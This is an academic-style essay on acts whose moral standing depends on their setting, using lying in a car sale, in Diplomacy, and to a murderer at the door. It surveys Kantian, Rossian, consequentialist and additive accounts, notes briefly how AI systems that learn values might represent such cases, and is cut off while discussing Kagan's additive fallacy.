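# Context-dependent value: acts that are right in one setting and wrong in another, and how learned systems can represent them

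## Acts whose moral standing depends on the setting

Many types of act are wrong in some circumstances and harmless, or even obligatory, in others. Philosophers most often use lying as the example, but killing, promise-breaking and lawbreaking show the same pattern. They disagree about what explains it. One fixed rule may yield different verdicts when the facts differ, or the badness of a lie may itself be present in some settings and absent in others. The question has recently become practical too, because companies train AI systems on human judgments of good and bad conduct, and a system that learned only that lying is bad would make mistakes in many ordinary situations.

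Most people judge a lie partly by its setting. A man who knows that his car's gearbox is about to fail tells a buyer that it is sound, and she pays him the full price. Nearly everyone condemns this lie. In Diplomacy, a board game whose players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, one player assures a rival that her fleet will stay in port and then attacks him with it. The rules don't hold players to what they tell each other, everyone at the table knew that when they sat down, and nearly everyone accepts the lie. In a third case, a killer asks a householder where his intended victim is, and the householder, who has hidden her upstairs, sends him down the road. Most people think this lie is permissible and many think it is a duty, though Kant argued in a 1797 essay that it is wrong.

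Like lying, breaking the law and hitting someone can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Illegality is normally a reason not to do something, as with shoplifting. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, it is a reason to act. Someone openly breaks a law against private conduct that no law should restrict, and a lawful act would be a weak protest. Similarly, it is wrong to punch someone to steal their wallet, but the victim can be justified in punching the mugger to escape.

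### What makes them the same type of act

The seller, the Diplomacy player and the householder all lie in the same sense. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the usual definition: to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Unlike an actor delivering a false line, the Diplomacy player wants her rival to believe her, since the lie is useless otherwise. A poker player who raises on a weak hand deceives without lying, because a bet is not a statement.

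Some philosophers define lying more narrowly. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a speaker lies only if she thinks the hearer has good grounds for taking her to be sincere, so someone who tells a robber "I have no money" does not lie. On their account, the Diplomacy player arguably does not lie either. Others count an untruth as a lie only if it violates a right of the hearer, which may also exclude the untruth told at the door. Under either definition, we would still need to explain why false words wrong a car buyer but not a Diplomacy player, and that explanation would become part of the definition of "lie". The broad definition keeps the question of what a lie is separate from the question of whether it is wrong.

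A type of act, such as lying, can occur any number of times, while a particular act happens only once but belongs to many types. A seller's remark about a gearbox, for example, can also be a lie, a sales pitch and a betrayal of trust. In *Ethics Without Principles*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view that morality can do without principles, told Marshall that a reason can only favour acting in a certain way, because no particular act exists yet while someone is still deliberating.

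How an act is described affects whether its moral standing varies with context. Hitting is sometimes wrong and sometimes not. But a mugger's punch also inflicts undeserved harm, and McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, hold that this counts against an act in every circumstance. A description can even be so full that hardly anything remains to vary, as when a seller lies for profit to a trusting buyer about a dangerous fault, with nothing else at stake. So when people call an act's standing context-dependent, they have a fairly short description in mind, usually one they teach to children, such as lying, hitting or breaking the law. The context is every other fact about the situation. A setting is narrower than a context. It is a recognisable kind of situation that brings its own expectations, like a card game or a sale.

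### Reasons and verdicts

"Lying is wrong" can mean that every lie is wrong, whatever the reasons for it, or only that being a lie always counts against an act. Philosophers call the first an absolute principle and the second, which is weaker, a contributory principle. Anyone who approves of the householder's lie has to give up the absolute principle but can keep the contributory one, because it allows other considerations to matter more. Some games seem to be counterexamples even to the contributory principle. McNaughton and Rawling, following Dancy, mention children's games in which lying is part of the fun, and they agree that in those games the fact that something is a lie does not count against it.

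*Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) explains the view behind this vocabulary in three levels. The lowest level consists of plain facts: the gearbox is failing, the seller knows it, and the buyer takes his word. These facts give rise to contributory reasons, each of which counts for or against the act without settling the matter alone. The fact that the seller's remark is a lie counts against it, while his need for money counts slightly in its favour. Together, the reasons determine the overall verdict, right or wrong. A feature's valence is the direction in which it counts, which can be positive, negative or zero.

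Contributory reasons are also called pro tanto reasons. Berker thinks the older label, "prima facie", is misleading because it suggests a reason that only looks like one at first glance, whereas a contributory reason keeps its force even when other reasons outweigh it. The three-level picture is also open to question. Berker argues that if reasons vary without limit, both in where they come from and in how they combine, it becomes unclear what anyone means by calling something a reason.

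Stronger reasons can outweigh a reason against an act. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, though the broken promise still counts for something. A fact about the context can also disable a reason, depriving it of all force. *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) gives the example of a coerced promise, which is perhaps no reason at all to do what one promised.

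A reason can also reverse, so that what normally counts against an act counts for it. The clearest examples concern belief. If something looks red, that is ordinarily a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows she has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no reason at all to believe it is red. In Dancy's detective example, a gun in the butler's cupboard is evidence against the butler, unless it looks as if someone wanted it found there, in which case it is evidence in his favor. Reversal can also be partial, so that the same fact counts both for and against an act. McNaughton and Rawling describe a freezing day in Moscow when the cold gives a visitor a reason to wear a coat and, if the visitor wants to impress some hardy hosts, also a reason to leave it off.

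Tucker separates a reason's polarity (for or against) from its magnitude, so context can also weaken or strengthen a reason without removing or reversing it. Made-up numbers show how these effects differ. Positive numbers count for an act, negative numbers count against it, and the sum determines the verdict. Berker points out that real reasons need not have numerical weights or combine by addition, so the numbers only illustrate the structure.

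| What happens to the reason | "It is a lie" | Everything else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| Others outweigh it | −5 | +50 | +45 |
| The context weakens it | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| The context disables it | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| The context reverses it | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Every row but the top one has a positive sum, so the verdict alone cannot distinguish these rows. People disagree about which row fits which case. With the killer at the door, the natural view is that there is still a reason against lying but a life matters far more. One could equally think that a killer has no claim to the truth, so the reason against lying to him has no force. In the game, the lie may carry no weight either way, or it may count in favour, since lying is part of what makes Diplomacy enjoyable.

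### Varying with the case, not with the judge

The claim that an act's rightness depends on context is different from moral relativism, though the two can sound alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes the main form of relativism as the thesis that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. In the most common version, that group is the one the person judging belongs to. "Polygamy is wrong" might then be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and not true or false in any further sense.

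Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, distinguishes relativism, which he was inclined to accept, from the view that what people ought to do depends on their situation. Jack ought to pay George ten dollars and Mary ought not, because Jack borrowed the money and Mary did not. Jack should drive on the left in England, and Mary should drive on the right in France. These differences are not relativism, since Jack and Mary may both be subject to the same demands to pay their debts and to drive on the side that law and custom lay down. Relativism about the truth of moral judgments requires two people to make conflicting judgments about the same particular case and both be fully correct.

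Suppose a visitor watching the game of Diplomacy calls the lie about the fleet wicked, while the players call it a decent opening. They are judging the same act, and a relativist can hold that both sides are right. Someone who believes only that the morality of lying depends on context can think the visitor is mistaken. A player who condemns the car seller in the morning and bluffs in the evening does not contradict herself, because she is judging two different acts.

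Custom makes the line between context-dependence and relativism harder to see, because the customs and expectations of the people involved are themselves facts about the case. If a newcomer sat down at the board believing that players had to keep their word, lying to him might well be wrong, because his belief would change the facts of the case, not who is judging it. Harman's test for relativism about what people ought to do is whether two people are subject to different moral demands that can't be explained by a more basic demand on both of them together with the differences in their situations. A shared demand, such as not betraying trust that others reasonably place in you, might explain the verdicts on both the seller and the Diplomacy player. If it does, the verdicts differ because the circumstances do, as with which side of the road to drive on. The difference is relativism if the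 most basic explanation is that car dealers have one code and players have another.

Some philosophers of language use "context" in another sense, which can cause confusion. They defend moral contextualism, the view that the meaning of "wrong" shifts with the situation of the person speaking, whereas the sale and the game differ in the setting of the act.

### Something must differ

If the lie in the sale is wrong and the lie in the game is not, the two must differ in some other way. Philosophers use the term supervenience for the principle that there can be no moral difference without some other difference. The idea in its modern form goes back to R. M. Hare, who argued in 1952 that if St Francis was a good man, then anyone exactly like him in every other respect, in exactly his circumstances, must have been good too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives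 the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second embezzlement could be right if it matched the first in every other way, including the sum, the method, the client's trust and all the consequences.

Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, gives a precise version, which in slightly simplified notation runs:

□ ∀F ∀x [ Fx → ∃G ( Gx ∧ □ ∀y ( Gy → Fy ) ) ]

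Here F ranges over moral properties such as wrongness, G ranges over "base" properties (roughly, the non-moral ones), and the box means "necessarily". The formula means that whenever something has a moral property, it also has some base property, possibly a very complicated one, such that anything else with that base property must have the moral property too. If x is the seller's lie and F is wrongness, then the lie has some base property G that guarantees wrongness. The lie in the game is not wrong, so it differs from the seller's lie in lacking G.

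But we cannot tell from the argument what G is. It could be a complete description of the sale, including the colour of the car and the weather that afternoon, and the game does not fit that description. Väyrynen stresses that supervenience requires only some difference or other, which is why philosophers who agree on hardly anything else in ethics can accept it. Supervenience does guarantee that true generalisations link the non-moral facts to the moral ones. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers generally agree that these generalisations are not moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

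Dancy's *On Moral Properties* distinguishes supervenience from resultance, the relation that "because" marks in "that was wrong because it was dishonest". The wrongness of the seller's lie results from a few facts: he knew about the gearbox, he hid it for money, and the buyer relied on him. The weather is not one of them. Supervenience requires that acts alike in every non-moral respect be alike morally, but acts that share only the few wrong-making facts can differ morally, since a further fact may interfere. Suppose the buyer is the killer, and he wants the car in order to reach his victim. All three facts still hold, yet it is no longer obvious that the lie is wrong.

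A version of supervenience also applies to judgments. Anyone who treats two cases as morally different while believing them alike in every base respect is making a mistake. An AI system that condemned a lie on Monday and approved of an identical lie on Tuesday would fail this requirement. But a system could meet the requirement and still be useless, for example if it judged lies by the length of the sentence. To judge the seller's lie, the bluff and the lie at the door correctly, a system must respond to the right differences between them. When the verdict changes from one case to another, does the rule change, or the force of a reason, or only the facts to which a constant rule applies? And what would a system that learns values from examples have to represent in order to condemn the seller's lie, accept the Diplomacy player's bluff, and approve of the lie that keeps the killer from finding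 his victim?

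## The view that the basic moral rule or value never changes

One answer is that only the facts change. A tax code charges two people different amounts because they earn different incomes, but the code is the same for both. The same basic moral rule may likewise apply to the seller, the Diplomacy player and the householder. Some philosophers who hold this view think the rule against lying has no exceptions. Others agree, but define "lie" to exclude untruths like the Diplomacy player's. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think no rule about lying is basic.

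### A rule without exceptions

Benjamin Constant, a French politician and writer, did much to make the case of the murderer at the door famous. In a pamphlet published in German in 1797, he complained that "a German philosopher" thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. The German edition identified the philosopher as Kant. Timmermann notes in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025) that Kant had never published this view. Kant nevertheless accepted that the view was his and defended it.

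Constant thought that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He argued that duties correspond to rights, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. He also insisted that we should never abandon a true principle because it seems unworkable, since it seems that way only because we lack a "middle principle" that tells us how to apply it. His example was the principle that laws bind only those who helped make them. A very small society can apply this directly, but a large one needs the further principle that people may take part through representatives.

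Kant's reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), begins by making the case harder. The householder cannot avoid answering yes or no, which rules out silence. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can have a right to "the truth", because whether a statement is true does not depend on anyone's will. People control only their truthfulness, that is, whether they say what they believe.
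2. A false answer does not wrong the killer, who has no right to force an answer. It wrongs humanity in general. Every lie does what it can to stop people believing one another, and contracts, with all the rights that rest on them, depend on that belief.
3. A truthful answer may harm the victim, but it does not wrong her. The householder was not free to do anything but tell the truth, so the harm is an accident.
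4. A liar must answer for whatever follows, even in court. The victim may have slipped out unnoticed, and the killer, sent away with a lie, may meet her in the street. If he had stayed to search the house, the neighbours might have caught him.
5. A middle principle can say more exactly how a rule applies, but it can never make exceptions, because a rule with exceptions is no longer universal.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about contracts, which is weak. If people lied only to killers, a car buyer would have no new reason to doubt her contract. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis.

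Some of Kant's defenders reply that the essay is about law, not ethics. In *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, Varden (2010) reads it as advice to a court. She argues that, on Kant's theory of justice, people have no enforceable right to one another's information, and words do not usually coerce anyone. A lie therefore wrongs a particular person only if it takes something that belongs to them, as when it damages their reputation or gets them to sign a contract. The seller's lie wrongs the buyer in this way, because it gets her money without her real consent. No court may punish the householder for telling the murderer the truth, since doing so does not count as intervening. If he lies, he has intervened and bears some responsibility if things go badly, like someone who gives a stranger false directions into a street where he gets robbed. Varden adds that nobody had a duty of this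 kind to Nazi officers, even though they claimed to represent the state, because a regime that stripped people of their rights was not a public authority.

Timmermann's *Introduction* (2025) to a book on the essay accepts that Kant was writing about law but denies that this softens Kant's position. If justice forbids an act, the act is morally impermissible overall, and Kant was just as strict about lying when he wrote about ethics. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he treats any untruthful declaration as a way of degrading oneself. Timmermann seems right. Varden's reading explains whom the lie wrongs and who would be liable for it, but even on her account the householder who lies to an ordinary murderer does wrong "in general".

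Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, offers a more thorough solution. Kant stated his supreme principle in several versions, and she argues that they lead to different conclusions about lying to the killer at the door. The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on any maxim, or personal policy, that one could not will as a law for everyone. Korsgaard takes this to mean that an act must still achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. False promises to repay a loan fail the test, because lenders would stop believing them. The lie to the killer passes, because he has presumably hidden his intentions and so thinks the householder takes him for an ordinary caller. Even if everyone lied to killers, he would still expect an honest answer.

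The Formula of Humanity requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. It rules out every lie, because a lie only works on someone who does not know about it and so cannot agree to it. Korsgaard resolves this by giving the two formulas different roles. Humanity is the standard for ordinary life. When people have to deal with evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, while Universal Law still sets the limits on what they may do. The basic principles are the same in the sale and at the door, but the circumstances determine which standard applies directly. Her account also explains why a householder might regret a lie that was clearly right, since it falls short of an ideal the householder still holds.

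But many killers do not hide their intentions. Pruss (2001) points out in *Lying, Deception and Kant* that the Gestapo's purpose was no secret when they asked whether there were Jews in the house. If everyone lied to such callers, the callers would know it, so the lie fails the test of Universal Law. Korsgaard had seen the problem, and says in a note that one should refuse to answer an open murderer and may lie in self-defence if he extorts an answer by force. This covers the case as Kant described it, but it is hard to reconcile with her claim that Universal Law binds us even in the worst circumstances.

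Pruss also denies that the lie to a secretive killer passes the universal law test. In *Kantian Maxims and Lying* (2000), he imagines a world in which people lie to murderers as a matter of natural law. A murderer would know this, and know that he is a murderer, so he would not believe the householder. Korsgaard can avoid this objection only if the maxim is "lie to people you believe are murderers". Pruss thinks people's maxims are rarely about their own beliefs. For example, someone who resolves to learn from the wise wants teachers who are wise, not teachers she thinks are wise.

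Pruss holds that lying is always wrong, because a liar asks for someone's trust while betraying it. Other deception can be innocent. A woman running from a murderer may drop her handkerchief on the left-hand road and take the right-hand one, since she has not asked him to trust her. This is probably the best argument for a rule without exceptions. Pruss would let the fugitive deceive her pursuer as much as she likes, as long as she does not lie to him, which is a reply to critics who often accuse absolutists of valuing truth above life. But it does not help the householder who has to answer yes or no, and most people will still think that lying is right in that case.

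The game Diplomacy is also a difficult case for an exceptionless rule against lying. Korsgaard excuses false stories told as jokes because a joke can amuse people without deceiving them, but a player's lie about a fleet has to deceive someone to work. She also considers whether people can agree in advance to be lied to, and wonders whether anyone who had agreed to this would still trust the liar. Diplomacy players do trust each other, at least enough for the lies to work. Anyone who accepts the rule but thinks these players do nothing wrong therefore has reason to say that their false assurances are not lies.

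### What counts as a lie

The usual definition of lying, which requires an intention to deceive, counts all three untruths as lies. Thomas Carson defends a rival definition, on which a liar must "warrant" the statement, that is, promise or guarantee, at least implicitly, that it is true. He arrived at it partly through cases in which nobody intends to deceive. In one, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student tells a dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated but punishes only students who confess. Carson thinks this is plainly a lie, because the student warrants the statement.

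Under Carson's definition, a person lies only if they guarantee that what they say is true. He describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, don't object when others do it, and know this about each other. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he guarantees nothing, so he does not lie. The same seems true of players in the board game Diplomacy, who know that nobody has to keep their word. If so, a rule against lying needs no exception for the game, because the players' false statements are not lies. The psychologist Paul Ekman says much the same of poker, where players know from the rules that deception will occur.

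Fallis (2009), in *What is Lying?*, replaces the guarantee with a norm of conversation. On his definition, you lie if you say something you believe to be false while believing that the norm "do not say what you believe to be false" is in effect. An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark is not lying, but a man who says it to impress a stranger at a party is. The norm can also be suspended for only part of a conversation. A Diplomacy player who falsely promises to keep her fleet in port may not be lying, but she is lying if she says her phone is dead to avoid lending it.

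Diplomacy is a less clear case than poker, however. The negotiators ignore what they tell each other, but Diplomacy players have to rely on some assurances because the game consists largely of alliances. Yorke, a columnist on a games shop's website, thinks the lies told in Diplomacy are real and immoral, and calls winning it an "evil achievement". Sherwood, in *A lie is a lie*, takes the same view of negotiation. On this view, a salesman who falsely says that his boss has forbidden a discount is lying, however common the tactic is.

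Letting expectations determine whether a statement is a lie also creates a problem. Carson objected to an earlier definition because it implied that a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who distrust him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that his own definition has the same result. If so, a car dealer's false claims would stop being lies once his reputation was bad enough. It seems to matter that the Diplomacy players have accepted the deception, not merely learned to expect it. Philosophers who study how a practice can license deception try to explain what that acceptance involves.

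The new definition is less helpful in the householder's case. The lie at the door works only if the killer takes it for an ordinary honest answer, as the householder intends. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* lists four conditions that together make a statement a lie on any reasonable definition: it is false, the speaker believes it is false, she intends to deceive, and she says it in a context where she assures others that it is true. The seller's remark about the gearbox meets all four, and the householder's answer appears to as well.

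The second version of Carson's definition requires only that the speaker intends to guarantee the statement, and a householder who is trying to sound convincing presumably does, even under duress. The first version is open to the objection that nobody can give a guarantee under duress, and Carson noticed that, on this version, a person whom an aggressor compels to speak cannot lie. But another of his leading examples of a lie is a witness who testifies falsely because he is afraid the defendant will kill him. If fear prevents the householder from giving a guarantee, it should also prevent the witness from giving one.

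Constant's appeal to rights fits the definitions of lying that require a lie to violate a right of the hearer. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius took this to be the right to judge freely. A person can give up this right by consenting to hear untruths, and can lose it when an innocent life is at stake. This definition distinguishes the three cases best. The car buyer has the right, the Diplomacy player's rival gave it up when he joined the game, and the killer has lost it.

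Critics find Grotius's definition of a lie both too narrow and too lax. They say the householder surely lies to the killer, whether or not the lie is justified. Grotius also has to say that someone who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood tells no lie, because the friend would have agreed to it. And we often need to know whom it would be wrong to deceive before we can know who has a right to the truth. Constant's test, that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, does not settle who has that right, since a court has a right to truthful testimony even when it may send a man to prison. The test would not have persuaded Kant either. He agreed that the lie does not wrong the killer, but he and Constant disagreed about whether an act that wrongs nobody in particular can still be wrong.

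### Only outcomes have basic value

For a consequentialist, none of this needs a definition of lying. On the simplest version, act-utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best expected effect on everyone's welfare. The value of an act *a* in a context *c* is then

V(a, c) = Σₒ P(o | a, c) × U(o)

where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P is the probability of each, and U is how good it would be. The context affects only the probabilities. U is the same at the car dealer's, at the board and at the door.

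On this view, we should expect lying to be wrong in some settings and right in others. The seller's lie will probably leave the buyer with a large repair bill, or with a car that breaks down on a motorway. The player's lie makes her rival lose a few wooden fleets in a game they both enjoy, and the householder's lie may save a life. Lying has no value of its own, but it usually does harm because, as Carson says, people cannot pursue their aims effectively when they act on false beliefs. When a lie does no harm, or prevents a greater harm, the objection to it no longer applies.

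The same reasoning applies to every other type of act, including the worst. Korsgaard, following Bernard Williams, complains that any act, however mean or savage, could lead to the best outcome. On this view, a utilitarian who committed such an act when it did lead to the best outcome would have nothing to regret, since it was the right thing to do. A consequentialist can answer that such situations hardly ever arise, but that is a claim about the world and might be false.

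Harmless lies raise a different difficulty. Carson's theory supports a moral presumption against harmful lies at least as strong as the act-utilitarian's. He imagines lying about his age to a stranger on a train and cannot see how it would hurt the stranger. The main drawback he finds is that it might make him less honest. In *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, James Mahon objects that this leaves out the ideas that lying is manipulative, violates the hearer's autonomy and abuses her trust. Kant had similarly argued, in a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that Timmermann quotes, that anyone who argues for truthfulness from the harm lies do has proved a duty of benevolence, which is different from the duty of truthfulness.

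Suppose the seller is honest about the gearbox but falsely says that the car used to belong to a vicar. The buyer pays what she would have paid anyway and never finds out. Many people would say he has wronged her slightly. An act-utilitarian can object to the lie's effect on the seller's habits or to the risk of discovery, but if the lie wronged anyone, it wronged the buyer. Rule-consequentialists, who assess acts by rules and rules by their results, can account for this a little better. Brad Hooker, for example, accepts a presumption against lying as such. But the reason for that presumption is still the rule's effect on people generally, not what the seller did to the buyer.

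Not everyone shares this intuition about harmless lies. Carson quotes his own students asking "What's the big deal?", and he concludes that appeals to intuition about lying end in an impasse. The harmless lie therefore does not refute consequentialism, but it gives those who share the intuition a reason to look for a theory, such as W. D. Ross's, in which being a lie counts directly against an act.

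### Where the context goes

To apply Kant's own rule, a speaker only has to know whether she is making a serious statement and whether she can avoid making it. She needs so little information about the context because the rule gives the same verdict on every lie, including a lie to the murderer at the door. Anyone who wants the more usual verdicts has to consider the rest of the context somewhere.

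When Korsgaard discusses lying to a murderer at the door, she brings context in through the maxim, which mentions the murderer and his deception. But any act passes the test of Universal Law if its description is specific enough. Pruss gives the example of a man who kills a noisy neighbour on the maxim of murdering all loud pianists who live in third-storey flats, trained as accountants and are exactly 181.223904 cm tall. Pruss replies that no sane person could act on such a maxim, because a neighbour's height has nothing to do with the reasons for killing him. That is true, but it means we have to know which facts are relevant before we can apply the test.

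On a narrower definition of lying, a speaker lies only when she vouches for what she says, so context helps determine what counts as a lie. The rule against lying can then stay as short as before, but applying it requires recognising when a speaker is vouching. The paper *The Moral Poker Face* argues that bluffing at poker is no model for everyday life, where people lack the shared knowledge that bluffing is part of the game. Even a competent speaker can misjudge the setting. Carson imagines a politician who mixes up his dates and delivers a comic speech, including an invented story about the President, to an audience that expects a serious one. Carson thinks the politician is not lying. Fallis imagines the reverse, a politician who tells serious falsehoods to an audience that expects jokes, and thinks this politician is lying. If both are right, judging whether someone lied requires knowing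 what he took the setting to be, as well as what it was.

A consequentialist has to predict what a lie will do. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is with his cousins, but the guards find him in the cemetery. The prisoner was wrong about where his comrade was, not about what he valued. Predictions can go wrong in the same way when they depend on what other people expect. For example, a Diplomacy player who wrongly assumes that a newcomer knows how the others play may do more harm with her lie than she predicted.

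## The view that a constant reason is sometimes outweighed

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic defence of the idea that an act's being a lie always counts against it but can be outweighed. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) looks for a position between Kant, who allowed no exceptions to duties such as truthfulness, and G. E. Moore, who thought our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thinks both theories are too simple to fit what people believe when they reflect on particular cases.

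### Prima facie duties

Ross's theory has several basic duties, which he calls prima facie duties, and any of them can be outweighed by another. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it an actual duty if it were not also of another morally significant kind. Ross lists fidelity, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but does not claim the list is complete. Fidelity includes the duty not to lie.

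In Ross's terms, the householder's answer to the killer tends to be wrong because it is a lie and right because it saves a life. He thinks these tendencies never vary and that only the overall verdict changes from case to case. Keeping a promise is prima facie right whatever else is true of the act, just as a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever its area.

Ross's main argument against Moore is a numerical example. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. Moore has to say that we should break the promise, but Ross thinks we should keep it unless the difference is much greater. A utilitarian might reply that broken promises also damage people's trust in one another, so the true totals are 1,000 + x for keeping the promise and 1,001 − y for breaking it. But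 we can raise B's benefit to 1,000 + x + y + z. Breaking the promise then produces z more good than keeping it, and even when z is small, Moore has to recommend breaking it, which still seems wrong. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not affect anyone else's trust, yet he still ought to keep it. The same reasoning explains why it is wrong for the seller to lie that his car used to belong to a vicar. He has broken faith with the buyer, even if the lie did her no harm.

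The theory also makes sense of the discomfort people can feel after doing the right thing. Ross says that when we break a promise in order to help someone in distress, we never stop recognising the duty to keep it. That would explain why someone who misses lunch with a friend for an excellent reason still owes the friend an apology. An act-utilitarian can recommend the apology only for the good it would do.

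The lie at the door is a less clear example, since few people think the householder owes the killer an apology. But suppose she tells the same lie to a neighbour who calls that evening, in case he repeats what he hears. She would probably want to explain herself to him the next day, and he could reasonably expect it. This supports Ross, but the killer's case suggests either that the reason against lying to him was very weak or that an outweighed reason can remain without causing any regret.

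Diplomacy players don't usually apologise for lying about their fleets. Ross can explain this because he thinks the duty not to lie comes from an implicit promise to be truthful, which people make when they enter into conversation or write a book that purports to be history and not fiction. A novelist makes no such promise, and Diplomacy players arguably make none about their moves. If so, the constant reason is a reason against breaking that promise, and a lie that doesn't break it may have nothing against it. This makes the theory more plausible, but it no longer implies that every lie is bad to some degree. A stricter follower of Ross could say instead that the lie about the fleet is slightly bad and that the fun of the game outweighs it.

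### Adding up the reasons

Ross has no formula for getting from prima facie duties to a verdict. He thinks we study the situation until we form an opinion about which duty is more pressing, and that we can never be certain we are right. He compares this to judging a poem, since nobody can deduce a poem's beauty from a list of its good and bad qualities. Critics may object that this leaves us without a principle for deciding. Ross replies that Moore has no principle either for comparing the value of some knowledge with the value of some pleasure.

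The additive model goes further than Ross and turns his picture into arithmetic. Each feature *i* has a fixed weight *w*, and the score of an act *a* is

S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(a)

where xᵢ(a) is 1 if the act has the feature and 0 if it does not. The model makes two separate assumptions: that a feature has the same weight in every case, and that weights combine by addition.

The sale and the game provide a simple test. Suppose that lying scores −5 in the sale and +2 in the game, where bluffing is part of the fun, and that candour scores 0 in both. We can try to reproduce these scores with a starting constant *c*, one amount *l* for lying and one amount *g* for being in a game:

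score = c + l × (lie) + g × (game)

In this model, lying has to change the score by the same amount in both settings, but it should lower the score by 5 in the sale and raise it by 2 in the game. The usual way to find the best compromise is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Here it sets l to the average of the two effects, (−5 + 2)/2 = −1.5, with g = 3.5 and c = −1.75.

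| Act | Score to match | Additive model | With an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie in the sale | −5 | −3.25 | −5 |
| Candour in the sale | 0 | −1.75 | 0 |
| Lie in the game | +2 | +0.25 | +2 |
| Candour in the game | 0 | +1.75 | 0 |

Every score in the additive column is off by 1.75. Worse, the model scores candour above lying in both settings, so a player who relied on it would never bluff. Changing *g* would not help, because *g* adds the same amount to the score of every act in the game.

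The last column comes from adding an interaction, an amount that applies only when an act is both a lie and in a game:

score = −5 × (lie) + 7 × (lie) × (game)

This matches all four scores, but a model with four adjustable numbers can match any four scores. It also does not settle whether the +7 outweighs the badness of the lie or changes how bad the lie is.

### A longer list of features

A defender of the additive model can say that "game" was the wrong feature and replace it with "is a lie that the players agreed to allow", weighted +7. The model is then additive again. The lie in the sale still scores −5, the lie in the game scores −5 + 7 = 2, and candour scores 0 because it has neither feature. The new feature has to specify a lie because honest statements are also moves the players agreed to. If it were only "is a move the players agreed to", candour in the game would score 7.

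The new feature gives these four acts the same scores as the interaction did, but the two can give different scores in other cases. A newcomer who thinks players must keep their word is in the game but has not agreed to let anyone lie to him. Lying to him scores +2 with the interaction and −5 with the new feature, and −5 seems closer to the truth. So a good feature can help explain why bluffing is acceptable, as well as making the scores add up. But because a new feature can replace an interaction, we have to say which features we are adding up before we can ask whether morality is additive.

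Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes a bomb with two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, that will destroy all life on Earth if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and two villains, unaware of each other, plan to flip one switch each at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do. No fixed weights for the two break-ins can add up to this result. Keeling accepts that the case need not trouble defenders of the additive model, because the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off. Many philosophers apply the model only to ultimate reasons like this one, not to facts that matter because of something else.

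*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses a similar move by the philosopher Graham Oddie. According to Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy and for a vicious person to be unhappy. Brown illustrates this by assigning a value of 6 to someone virtuous and happy, 4 to someone virtuous and unhappy, 2 to someone vicious and unhappy, and 0 to someone vicious and happy. Happiness adds 2 to a virtuous life but subtracts 2 from a vicious one, so it has no fixed value. Oddie's solution is to replace happiness with "getting one's just deserts", which a vicious person does by being unhappy. Virtue is then always worth 4 and just deserts 2, and these values add up to the correct total in all four cases.

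Oddie requires features that can occur in every combination, which limits what his method can do. With two such features, the scores of the act that has both and the act that has neither must add up to the same total as the scores of the other two acts. The scores in the sale and the game are −5, 0, 2 and 0, which cannot be divided into two pairs with equal totals. The feature "is a lie that the players agreed to allow" avoids this constraint only because no act can have it without being a lie. One might therefore doubt that it is a separate reason, since an amount that never appears without the −5 looks more like a correction to it.

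### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers often rely on the additive model without saying so. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised what he called contrast arguments, which compare two cases that differ in only one factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) gives the best-known example, from a 1975 article by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. The argument goes:

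1. The two cases are alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Jones behaves as badly as Smith.
3. If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike.
4. So killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

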